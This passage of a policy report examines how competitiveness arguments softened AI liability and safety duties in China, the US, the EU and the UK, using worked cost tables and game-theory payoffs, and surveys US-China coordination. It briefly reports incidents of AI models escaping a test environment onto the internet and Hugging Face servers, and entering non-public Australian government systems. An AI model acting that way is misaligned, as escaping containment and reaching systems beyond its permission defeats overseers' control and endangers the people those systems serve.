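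Under that test, OpenAI could argue in the California suits that a duty to protect every distressed user would make it impossible for the industry to offer general-purpose chatbots. The families would reply that employers in *Kuciemba* faced potentially unlimited claims over a virus they had not created, whereas OpenAI designed ChatGPT and can change how it responds.

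## What the cases have in common, and what they mean for liability standards

For each case, the table shows where the competitiveness argument appears, what happened to the duty, and a judgement on whether the result would have been the same without the argument.

| Case | Where the argument appears | What happened to the duty | Same result without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI rules (2023) | A general principle in the final text | Regulators turned the accuracy duty into a duty of effort and narrowed others | Probably for accuracy, probably not for the rest |
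| China, Hangzhou judgment (2025) | Operative reasons, one of four | Court chose fault over strict liability | Probably |
| US, Rytr order (2025) | Operative reasons, resting on a finding that Rytr broke no law | FTC cancelled the ban on one tool | Legal theory very likely dropped anyway, order perhaps |
| US, crash reports (2025) | The transport secretary's announcement | NHTSA cut the list of crashes and extended a deadline | Mostly |
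| California, SB 1047 (2024) | Half a sentence of the veto message | Governor vetoed a duty of care; a disclosure law followed | Possibly |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025–26) | Governor's memorandum and announcement | Disclosure replaced a duty of safeguards; fines fell by 90 per cent | Probably not |
| Colorado (2026) | Governor's 2024 statement; executive order; Justice Department press release | Legislature replaced a duty of care with notices | Probably without the federal pressure, probably not without the governor's concerns |
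| EU, AI Liability Directive (2025) | Statements around the withdrawal | Commission withdrew the proposal | Not in 2025, but it might have failed later |
| EU, AI Act amendments (2026) | One of 47 recitals; press releases | Legislators postponed high-risk duties and lowered some fines | Some delay very likely, lower fines probably not |
| UK, growth duty (since 2017) | The statute itself | Regulators must consider growth; five report changed decisions | Mostly |
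| UK, promised AI bill (2024–26) | Interviews and press reports | Ministers introduced no bill | Probably not |
| US, copyright suits (2025–26) | Companies' and government's briefs | No new exception for the industry | Very probably |
| US, *Garcia* (2025) | The company's request to dismiss | Judge let most claims proceed | The argument failed |

Only the Hangzhou court and the FTC included the competitiveness argument in the operative reasons for their decisions, and both had another legal ground for the same result. In the other cases, the argument appears mostly in announcements, instructions to officials, briefs and interviews.

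Competitiveness arguments probably mattered most where officials put the fewest reasons on the formal record, as with the shelved British bill, the New York rewrite and the narrower Chinese rules. Judges and agencies rely on the law because they have to give reasons that others can challenge, whereas a minister can shelve a bill without having to do so. Part of this pattern may come from the method, though, because it attributes a decision to competitiveness by default when officials give no other reason.

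The EU's liability directive is the hardest case to judge. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, reports that by October 2024 France said the proposal "does not seem justified", and Belgium, Czechia and Austria had reservations. The governments might have stopped it even without the push for simplification. But Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for it, was publicly defending it on the day his colleagues decided to withdraw it, which suggests that the push determined when it was withdrawn.

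These cases cannot show how often competitiveness arguments succeed, because the report includes only cases in which someone made one. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law.

### Care gives way to disclosure

Colorado, California and New York each gave up a duty to prevent harm and kept or created duties to publish information. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to publish safety protocols and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The disclosure laws that followed contain no such ban. The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, calls the bill "centrally a transparency bill", which would make California's change smaller than it looks. That description fits the published protocols but not the ban.

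Disclosure is an easy compromise because nobody has to settle how much testing is enough, but it may not be a stable one. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the FTC's proposed policy statement suggests that federal law may displace even Colorado's narrower replacement for its original AI law.

The change also affects ordinary lawsuits. When a company breaks a statute meant to prevent the harm in question, American courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to the legal website Lawfare. If a statute required developers to test for dangerous drug combinations and one skipped the test, the patient on the blood thinner could use that breach against the company. But if the statute required only a published safety plan, a company could leave drug combinations out of its plan without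 breaking the law, and the patient would have to prove that a careful company would have tested for them.

Crash reporting breaks the pattern, because there NHTSA softened a disclosure duty.

### Illegal content, children and physical danger

Duties concerning illegal content, child safety and fake nude images seldom gave way to competitiveness arguments. The Hangzhou judges were strict about illegal content. Chinese regulators dropped the duty to guard adults against over-reliance but kept it for minors, and President Trump's order against state AI laws spared those on child safety. The EU banned "nudification" tools in the same law that postponed its high-risk duties. In these cases the victims are easy to picture, and few companies want to defend the product in public. American states have moved the same way. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy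 group Engine, lists chatbots and children among the main subjects of state AI legislation.

Even when the aim is to protect children, a duty of care is harder to pass than a specific ban. Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would require platforms to use reasonable care when they design features that keep minors engaged, while the House-passed KIDS Act omits that duty.

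Physical danger protects duties against softening less than the other two do. NHTSA still requires reports of every death, but no longer of driver-assistance crashes that lead only to a tow. The EU's delay covers AI in lifts and medical devices. Officials protected duties triggered by serious injury more firmly than duties meant to catch a danger before it injures anyone.

Several cases do not fit these patterns. The EU kept its strict liability for software on schedule while it postponed the high-risk duties. Legislators had agreed on the software rule before the simplification drive began, and companies have to pay only after harm occurs, so the rule requires nothing of them on the day it takes effect. Illinois added an audit duty. According to Engine, the New York Senate passed a bill against algorithmic discrimination in 2026 that resembles the law Colorado had just dropped and adds independent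 audits.

### What the argument does to a standard of care

Suppose the company behind the patient's chatbot can choose between three levels of care. It can release the chatbot without testing its drug advice, test the most common drug combinations, or test every known dangerous combination and add a check that stops the chatbot from approving any of them. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

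| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm to patients | Total | Total if the highest level also costs the country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Middle | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Highest | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

If only the cost of care and the patients' injuries count, the highest level of care has the lowest total cost, at 6. Judges in negligence cases often ask whether a precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, a test American lawyers call the Hand formula after Learned Hand, the judge who also wrote *The T.J. Hooper*. Moving from the middle level to the highest costs 3 more and prevents 4 in harm, so a company that stopped at the middle would be careless.

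Now suppose the company persuades the judge that the highest level would also cost the country 2, because a slower release would let foreign chatbots take the market. Moving from the middle level to the highest now costs 5 and still prevents only 4 of harm. The middle level therefore has the lower total of costs and harm, 7 compared with 8, and becomes the standard of care. A company that meets it spends 2 and owes nothing, and patients bear 5 of harm instead of 1.

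If the figures are right, the company saves 3, the public avoids a loss of 2, and patients lose 4, so the country gains 1. But negligence law does not make the company or the public compensate the patients. Commissioner Earl assumed that Losee would be compensated by sharing in the general good.

The result also depends on the size of the national loss, which is hard to know. If the loss is below 1, the highest level of care still has the lowest total cost. A judge who accepts a figure of 2 when the true one is 0.5 leaves the country 0.5 worse off and the patients 4 worse off. The Hangzhou court, the FTC and the Justice Department did not estimate the loss. The European Commission did estimate what companies would save in paperwork, but that saving belongs in the cost of care, as does a company's own lost profit. A judge who also treats that profit as a national loss counts it twice. The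 national loss can include only losses that the company does not bear itself, such as the loss of know-how that other firms would have picked up or of an advantage to the armed forces.

Under strict liability, no judge sets a standard of care, so the court does not weigh the national loss. The company pays for the harm as well as the care, so its total cost is 12, 7 or 6 depending on the level of care, and it chooses the highest level because that costs it the least. LawAI, a research institute, argues more generally in a blog post that a strictly liable company keeps adding precautions until the next one costs more than the harm it would prevent. LawAI expects courts in AI negligence cases to ask only whether a company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

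The company would pay 6 under strict liability and 2 under the softened standard, which helps explain why industry resists strict liability so firmly. American judges seem unlikely to adopt it on their own. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts probably won't impose it on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. The competitiveness argument may therefore affect which liability rule applies, as well as the level of care required.

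Strict liability works this way only if patients recover most of what they lose. If half the harm leads to payment, the company's total bill is 6 at the lowest level, 4.5 at the middle level and 5.5 at the highest, so it chooses the middle level. It chooses the highest level only when patients recover more than three quarters of their losses. Under negligence with the high standard, that threshold falls to 60 per cent, because a company that meets the standard owes nothing for the harm that remains. For a patient who can't get the test records, the rules on evidence may matter more than the choice between fault and strict liability.

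### The case against strict liability

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the failure to account for wider benefits as the main defect of strict liability. Under strict liability, he argues, a company bears all the costs of its product but collects only some of the benefits. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used its model's dosage advice for self-harm would train the model to refuse far more questions than is good for patients.

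Suppose the chatbot earns the company 5.5 before the cost of care and gives patients another 4 in benefits that they don't pay for. With the high standard of care, the company pays 5 under negligence and stays in the market. Under strict liability it pays 6 and leaves the market, although the chatbot is worth 3.5 more than it costs. Ramakrishnan thinks this has probably happened with vaccines.

In a reply that Ramakrishnan quotes, Steven Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising the activity. A subsidy of 1 would keep the company in the market at the highest level of care. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not stop the model from refusing dosage questions, because each answer would still expose the company to a claim. Only a payment tied to particular answers would stop the refusals, and he doubts that legislators could design one.

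His objection is convincing for misuse but less so for plain errors, and he concedes much of this. When a model encourages a suicidal user to die or validates a psychotic user's delusions, he would let a jury infer carelessness from the event, or make the company prove that it had been careful. American courts treated exploding boilers similarly in *Rose*. A plainly false answer about a well-known drug combination would probably qualify for this treatment, while a plausible diagnosis that turned out wrong would not. In the example, this rule would push the company towards the highest level of care and still let it defend a reasonable mistake.

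### Does liability chill innovation?

Liability harms a country's competitiveness only if it slows the industry down. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that lawsuits would drive small AI companies out of business and make America lose its lead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists technologies that flourished under limited liability, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and the internet. But such a list can't show that they flourished because liability was limited. Medical device makers face a large share of American product liability suits, and their industry is still research-intensive.

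Economists have tested the claim, mostly on medical products. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They found that average liability costs raised research spending relative to firm size by 15 per cent, and that only very high costs reduced it. The increase was larger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that companies were designing out the causes of lawsuits. However, the data come from one short period, and companies that make novel, risky products may have both large insurance bills and large research budgets without one causing the other.

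Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have since used changes in the law and in litigation to get better evidence of cause and effect. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) studies American states that capped what patients could win for pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, patents on medical instruments were about 14 per cent lower where a cap applied, with most of the difference appearing after five years. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not change. Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make mistakes less likely, so reducing that fear shrinks the market for safer devices. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery, and there was no significant fall among the most valuable patents.

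That study is about the liability of a technology's users, not its makers. The closest AI parallel is a hospital that looks for a safer chatbot because it fears being sued over its current one.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024; journal publication 2026) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit over one kind of device, it became about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that kind. These lawsuits took about seven years on average. Rivals in the same line applied less often too, but their drop was smaller. New products recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, patenting did not fall, and other kinds of device were unaffected. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer.

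A 40 per cent drop for seven years is a real loss, and the later recovery would not have helped a patient who needed one of those devices during that time. Legal advice may have caused some of the delay, since lawyers tell companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a suit, when the change can look like an admission. The sample contains only large companies, so the study can't show how such a lawsuit affects a start-up.

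The same study, by Galasso and Luo, found that public information about injuries significantly affects the likelihood of lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration collected some injury reports for about 100 kinds of device in a database that it never opened to the public. New York's law similarly keeps AI incident reports out of public records requests, so its reporting duty may do little to help injured people sue.

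### When suppliers walk away

The best evidence for a chilling effect comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its product failed, and patients with its implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Suppliers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. DuPont and other large companies earned very little from implants, so they stopped selling materials to implant makers, including those whose products had caused no trouble.

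Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared implant patents with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. American companies' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign implant makers, who had easier access to other suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants can't explain the whole fall. DuPont's own research on polymers did not decline.

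In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. This is not an estimate of the net loss, because they did not subtract the value of any injuries avoided by having fewer new implants.

They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because a few large companies supply general-purpose models to many small ones that would go bankrupt if sued. The parallel is closest for a developer that lets anyone use its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Like DuPont, it may earn little or nothing from each use and cannot control how people use the model. A developer that sells access to its model has less reason to leave the market, because it earns money from every customer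 and can cut off a dangerous one.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, would do nearly the opposite of what Congress did in 1998. It would make a developer that releases weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from later versions and uses, and would exempt the businesses that build on the model. The limit to foreseeable catastrophes should prevent a flood of ordinary claims like those against DuPont. The bill might still end open releases of the most capable models, and legislatures should decide whether they want that before passing such a bill.

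Recent work on AI liability is theoretical, so it doesn't measure the size of any chilling effect. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2025), find that making the businesses that run a chatbot liable is worthwhile only if it gets them to monitor it, and that the best rule may change as the technology does. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, derives conditions under which anything from no liability to strict liability is best for medical AI, and warns that developers can shape the records that a later lawsuit will depend on. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for flaws. Partial liability can be better than full liability in this model because an attacker who expects quick repairs strikes sooner.

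Together with the older studies, this work gives little support to the claim that liability of any kind harms innovation. It supports a narrower worry about suppliers who bear large, unpredictable liability for products that earn them little. Placing the liability on the company that designs and sells the product addresses that worry without lowering the standard of care.

### Helping an industry without lowering its duty

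If the national loss in the example comes from the cost of taking care, a government can pay part of that cost, such as by funding a public testing service or a computing cluster like the one California plans. Uniform rules also help. Nannini argues that the withdrawal of the EU directive hurt the European start-ups it was meant to help, because they now face 27 national liability regimes and, unlike Google, can't afford to study them. Neither measure helps if the loss comes from delay itself, since money can't always speed up a test.

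The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 for nuclear power, deals with a different problem, the accident too large for any company to insure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), compensation comes in two layers:

- The owner of a nuclear plant must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site.
- If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 large reactors pay equal shares, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a surcharge.

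Together these provide up to $16.3 billion for one accident, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would then decide whether to pay more. In return for the cap, owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. A neighbour, unlike Harvey Losee, would not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

The Act has never faced a large accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to the most claims, which cost about $71 million. Critics compare the cap with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. A critic quoted in Three Mile Island Alert's *Nuclear industry critics take aim at liability cap extension* said 20 to 25 American reactors share the Fukushima design. Payments could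 also be slow, because no owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

Opponents are right to call the cap a subsidy, because the industry does not pay for the worst accidents it could cause. Whether the cap also makes owners less careful is a separate question. Suppose a reactor has a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $40 billion of harm, and a $20 million repair would remove the risk. The expected harm is $40 million, so the repair is worth making. But the whole industry would expect to pay only $16.3 million, and the reactor's owner only a small part of that, so liability alone would not get the repair made. The owner would also lose the reactor in such an accident, which is a strong reason to be careful, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require the repair as a condition of the licence.

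AI developers have weaker reasons of both kinds to be careful. A company whose model helps someone attack a power grid still has the model afterwards, and no American agency licenses models. Copying the liability cap but not the licensing would remove part of the incentive to be careful without replacing it.

The Act also bears on arguments about young industries. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the cap helped to encourage private investment in a new technology. Congress has extended the scheme five times, most recently to the end of 2065, 108 years after it began. The Hangzhou judges and the FTC both described the AI industry as being at an early stage, and the nuclear example suggests that protection given to a young industry may continue even if it is given an end date.

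### Shields, caps and pools for AI

Some AI proposals would protect companies from liability without creating a fund for victims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers that accept oversight by private bodies from tort claims over users' misuse, but not from statutory claims. A milder version would only presume that these developers had been careful. An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026 went further. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would protect a developer from suits over catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Families would therefore bear the loss if a developer that had published the reports was merely careless.

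*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, warns against granting blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate. It also describes a drawback of ordinary liability that the example leaves out. After an accident, companies and insurers may prefer to call lawyers rather than engineers, and hide what they learn because it could prove negligence. Ramakrishnan has the same concern about developers who would rather not look for dangers in their models, and concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation.

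Other proposals are closer to the nuclear scheme. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a federal insurance programme on the Price-Anderson model. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses but introduce it in stages, after the government has built a database of AI incidents. That order is sensible because insurers can't set a price without knowing how often incidents happen.

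A shared pool would be harder to build for AI than for nuclear power. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15 billion at $158 million each. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. If the same sum had to come from them, each would owe $2.5 billion. Most of them could afford it, but a start-up could not, so each company's share would have to depend on its size or how widely people use its models.

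## What the cases mean for agreements between states

Suppose Canada's government is considering a duty to test frontier models before release. Its industry minister could argue against it by pointing out that the UK has shelved such a duty, and that British ministers delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration. This argument requires no evidence that the duty would harm Canada. One country's decision to weaken its duties can thus give others a reason to weaken theirs. States could stop this by agreeing to keep their duties strict, but whether each keeps the agreement depends on what it would gain by breaking it.

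### When undercutting pays

Suppose two countries, A and B, both have frontier developers. Each country either requires thorough safety tests before release (a strict duty) or does not (a light duty). A model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens both countries, whichever one it came from.

The numbers are invented. Each country starts with 10 points and loses 4 if at least one country has a light duty. If only one has a light duty, its companies release sooner and take business worth 6 points from the other country's companies. Each cell lists A's points first, then B's.

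| | B strict | B light |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A light | 12, 0 | 6, 6 |

If state B imposes a strict duty, state A gets 12 points with a light duty and 10 with a strict one. If B imposes a light duty, A gets 6 points with a light duty and 0 with a strict one. A therefore does better with a light duty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 6 points, although both would have had 10 if they had both imposed strict duties. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

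Now suppose that an early release takes business worth only 2 points.

| | B strict | B light |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 10, 10 | 4, 8 |
| A light | 8, 4 | 6, 6 |

A now prefers a strict duty if B is strict, because 10 is more than 8, and still a light duty if B is light, because 6 is more than 4. This is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. With these numbers, A should keep its strict duty if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

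An agreement needs inspections and penalties in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that breaks its promise gains 2 points. In the stag hunt, a country that does so loses 2 points, so the agreement mainly has to let each country see what the other is doing.

### Which table fits

When a danger crosses borders, a state gains from having weaker safety duties than other states only if the business it attracts is worth more than the harm that results. Local companies lose less business under a duty on products sold in a country, like most duties in the EU's AI Act, than under a duty on training, which a developer can avoid by training abroad.

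The choice also changes if B's light duty endangers only B's patients. In the example with 2 points of business, A then gets 8 by staying strict when B is light and 6 by copying B. A should therefore keep its strict duty whatever B does, and it needs no treaty.

How long an advantage lasts is the hardest fact to establish. A three-month head start in chatbots is worth little if customers can easily switch. But The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, wins the competition. Anyone who believes this will value an early release at far more than 6 points and expect every rival to undercut. Much of the disagreement about treaties is therefore about how much an early release is worth, which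 nobody has measured.

Ministers may also misjudge the number. A minister who hears from developers every week, but never from the people who could be hurt later, can easily estimate 6 points when the true figure is 2.

### Do governments follow one another?

Official documents cite other countries' lighter rules. Draghi compared the EU with "other blocs", and the notes on the UK's Regulating for Growth Bill name four countries that are moving faster. The US Justice Department told the judge in the OpenAI case about rivals that do not consistently respect American intellectual property. These documents show that the argument appears in the EU, the UK and the US, but not that it decided the result.

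Chinese writers have also used a rival's light regulation as a warning. In July 2026 the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, about two OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills, and the models got onto the internet and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong calls the incident an example of what happens when a country pays too little attention to safety, but writes that the EU's strict supervision is bad for innovation.

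The United States has tried to change European rules directly. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations on American technology companies. In April the US mission in Brussels objected to a draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. On 24 November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules.

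Lutnick made his offer five days after the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties, so the offer cannot explain the proposal, though the earlier threats may have encouraged it. The Commission has repeatedly said that its digital rules are not up for negotiation. American pressure seems to have had limited effect on the final amendments. They kept the duties that matter most to American developers, those on the most powerful models, and added a ban prompted by the chatbot of an American company, xAI.

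Domestic causes explain many of the other changes at least as well as foreign competition does. Colorado's governor had objected to his state's duty of care before Trump returned to office, the EU's technical standards were late, and the road safety agency wanted less paperwork. The Hangzhou judges named no foreign rival. China also tightened its rules on companion chatbots in 2026 while US federal agencies were loosening theirs, which is hard to explain if each country simply loosens its rules when the other does.

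Companies could still move to wherever the rules are lightest. *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that developers may train models in lax jurisdictions and process users' data in countries with weak privacy law, and that regulators may then compete to loosen their rules. It gives no example of a company that has done so. A possible example, in Zhou Li's commentary *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), is OpenAI's decision in April 2026 to pause a large computing project in north-east England until energy costs and regulation were more suitable. But lighter safety duties would not have cut the price of electricity, which is about four times as high for British industry as for its American competitors, or the wait for a grid connection, which can be three to eight years for a new site.

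### Exporters and the strictest market

Strict rules can also spread, because a company that wants to sell in the EU may apply EU rules everywhere rather than pay to make two versions of its product. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, although the US government had objected to the draft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities to comply with EU rules, users in the US benefit from the same tests.

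There may be a similar effect inside the United States. Merits & Tree estimates that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, which would give their similar laws national reach.

The Brussels effect is weaker where companies can cheaply make a separate version for each market. A chatbot provider can show a warning to users in France and switch it off in Texas. Yao and colleagues cite a forecast by the market research company IDC that by 2028 about 70 per cent of multinational companies will have to run separate AI systems in different jurisdictions. If so, the effect may last longest for duties on building a model, because a developer usually trains a model once for the whole world.

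### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments first tried to coordinate through summits. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the United States, China, the UK and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the UK refused.

Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government gave a different reason for not signing the statement, which it said lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Britain's refusal therefore does not show that it accepted the competitiveness argument, although its ministers were delaying their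 AI bill that same month.

Three days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included protecting American technologies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An office created to help countries agree on safety tests now also had to resist other countries' rules. Testing continued in both countries, so the new names suggest a bigger change than occurred, especially in Britain.

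Researchers and officials in China built their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Its name includes both safety and development, which the US government was starting to treat as competing goals.

More than 80 countries, including the United States, the UK and China, endorsed a declaration at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration was voluntary and contained no specific safety duties, which helps explain its wide support. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Yao and colleagues conclude that the Paris and New Delhi summits both played down safety in favour of development, innovation and investment.

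Scientists continued to cooperate. More than 100 experts, nominated or recruited from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel of 40 members and held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July.

### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the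 agreement a treaty, but the published aims do not oblige members to impose any particular duty on their developers.

Apart from China, none of the founders Xinhua names is home to a leading frontier developer. The others have no early release to protect, so under the payoff tables they lose little by signing. For the same reason, their promises would do little to reassure Washington or Beijing.

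Many members want the organisation to help them get access to AI. Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, quotes World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. A country without computing power or data in its own languages cares more about access to AI than about which duty binds a company in California. Yao and colleagues describe the organisation as a platform aimed mainly at such countries.

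### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

In the same essay, Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

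Qing Yuan calls for red lines that nobody may cross and for human control over AI, but does not propose slowing down and wants industry to have room to experiment. The essay favors letting each state choose the model of regulation that suits it, rather than imposing a single template. It blames mistrust partly on countries that restrict exports and form closed clubs, clearly referring to the United States.

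The essay's plan for cooperation does not match the danger it warns about. Qing Yuan would build trust by starting with projects of low political sensitivity, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster rescue. None of these would show whether a frontier developer in Beijing or San Francisco is losing control of a model. Yao and colleagues count testing systems, risk frameworks and incident reports among the topics of low sensitivity, and starting with those would address the danger much more directly.

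### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, which would have been much harder to discuss.

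*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders' summit in Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement, but that Trump and Xi agreed to create a regular dialogue and an alert channel. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This was the rivalry version of the competitiveness argument, but he still accepted the channel, perhaps because it does not slow developers down.

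In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Trump said they would do "some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new one will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

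Plans for the alert channel are similarly vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that no public statement specifies who will staff it, what counts as a serious incident or what happens after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

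Under a channel that links only the US and China, nobody would also have had to tell Australia about a recent accident involving one of its government services. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of the Australian government's service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

### Duties that can cross borders

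Incident reporting, testing methods and disclosure are the easiest duties to agree on, for largely the same reason that they were easier to pass in California and New York. Two governments can use the same incident form even if only one country's courts require fault for liability. They can agree on how to measure whether a model helps with pathogens without agreeing on what score should stop a release. A published safety framework needs no treaty, because officials in Beijing can read it as soon as a company posts it online.

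These duties also suit a stag hunt, because they let each country see what the other is doing. They would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country gains by undercutting its rival even when it knows the rival is strict.

Incident reporting still needs work on definitions and deadlines. Even California and New York, whose laws are very similar, set different deadlines. Qing Yuan complains that countries have no common rules for reporting security flaws in AI models, and that in 2026 this delayed the response to flaws in widely used open-source models, which harmed companies in dozens of countries.

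Testing methods can reveal dangerous information, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains instructions for attacking one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Verification is harder still. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training processes. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home.

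### Why shared liability is harder

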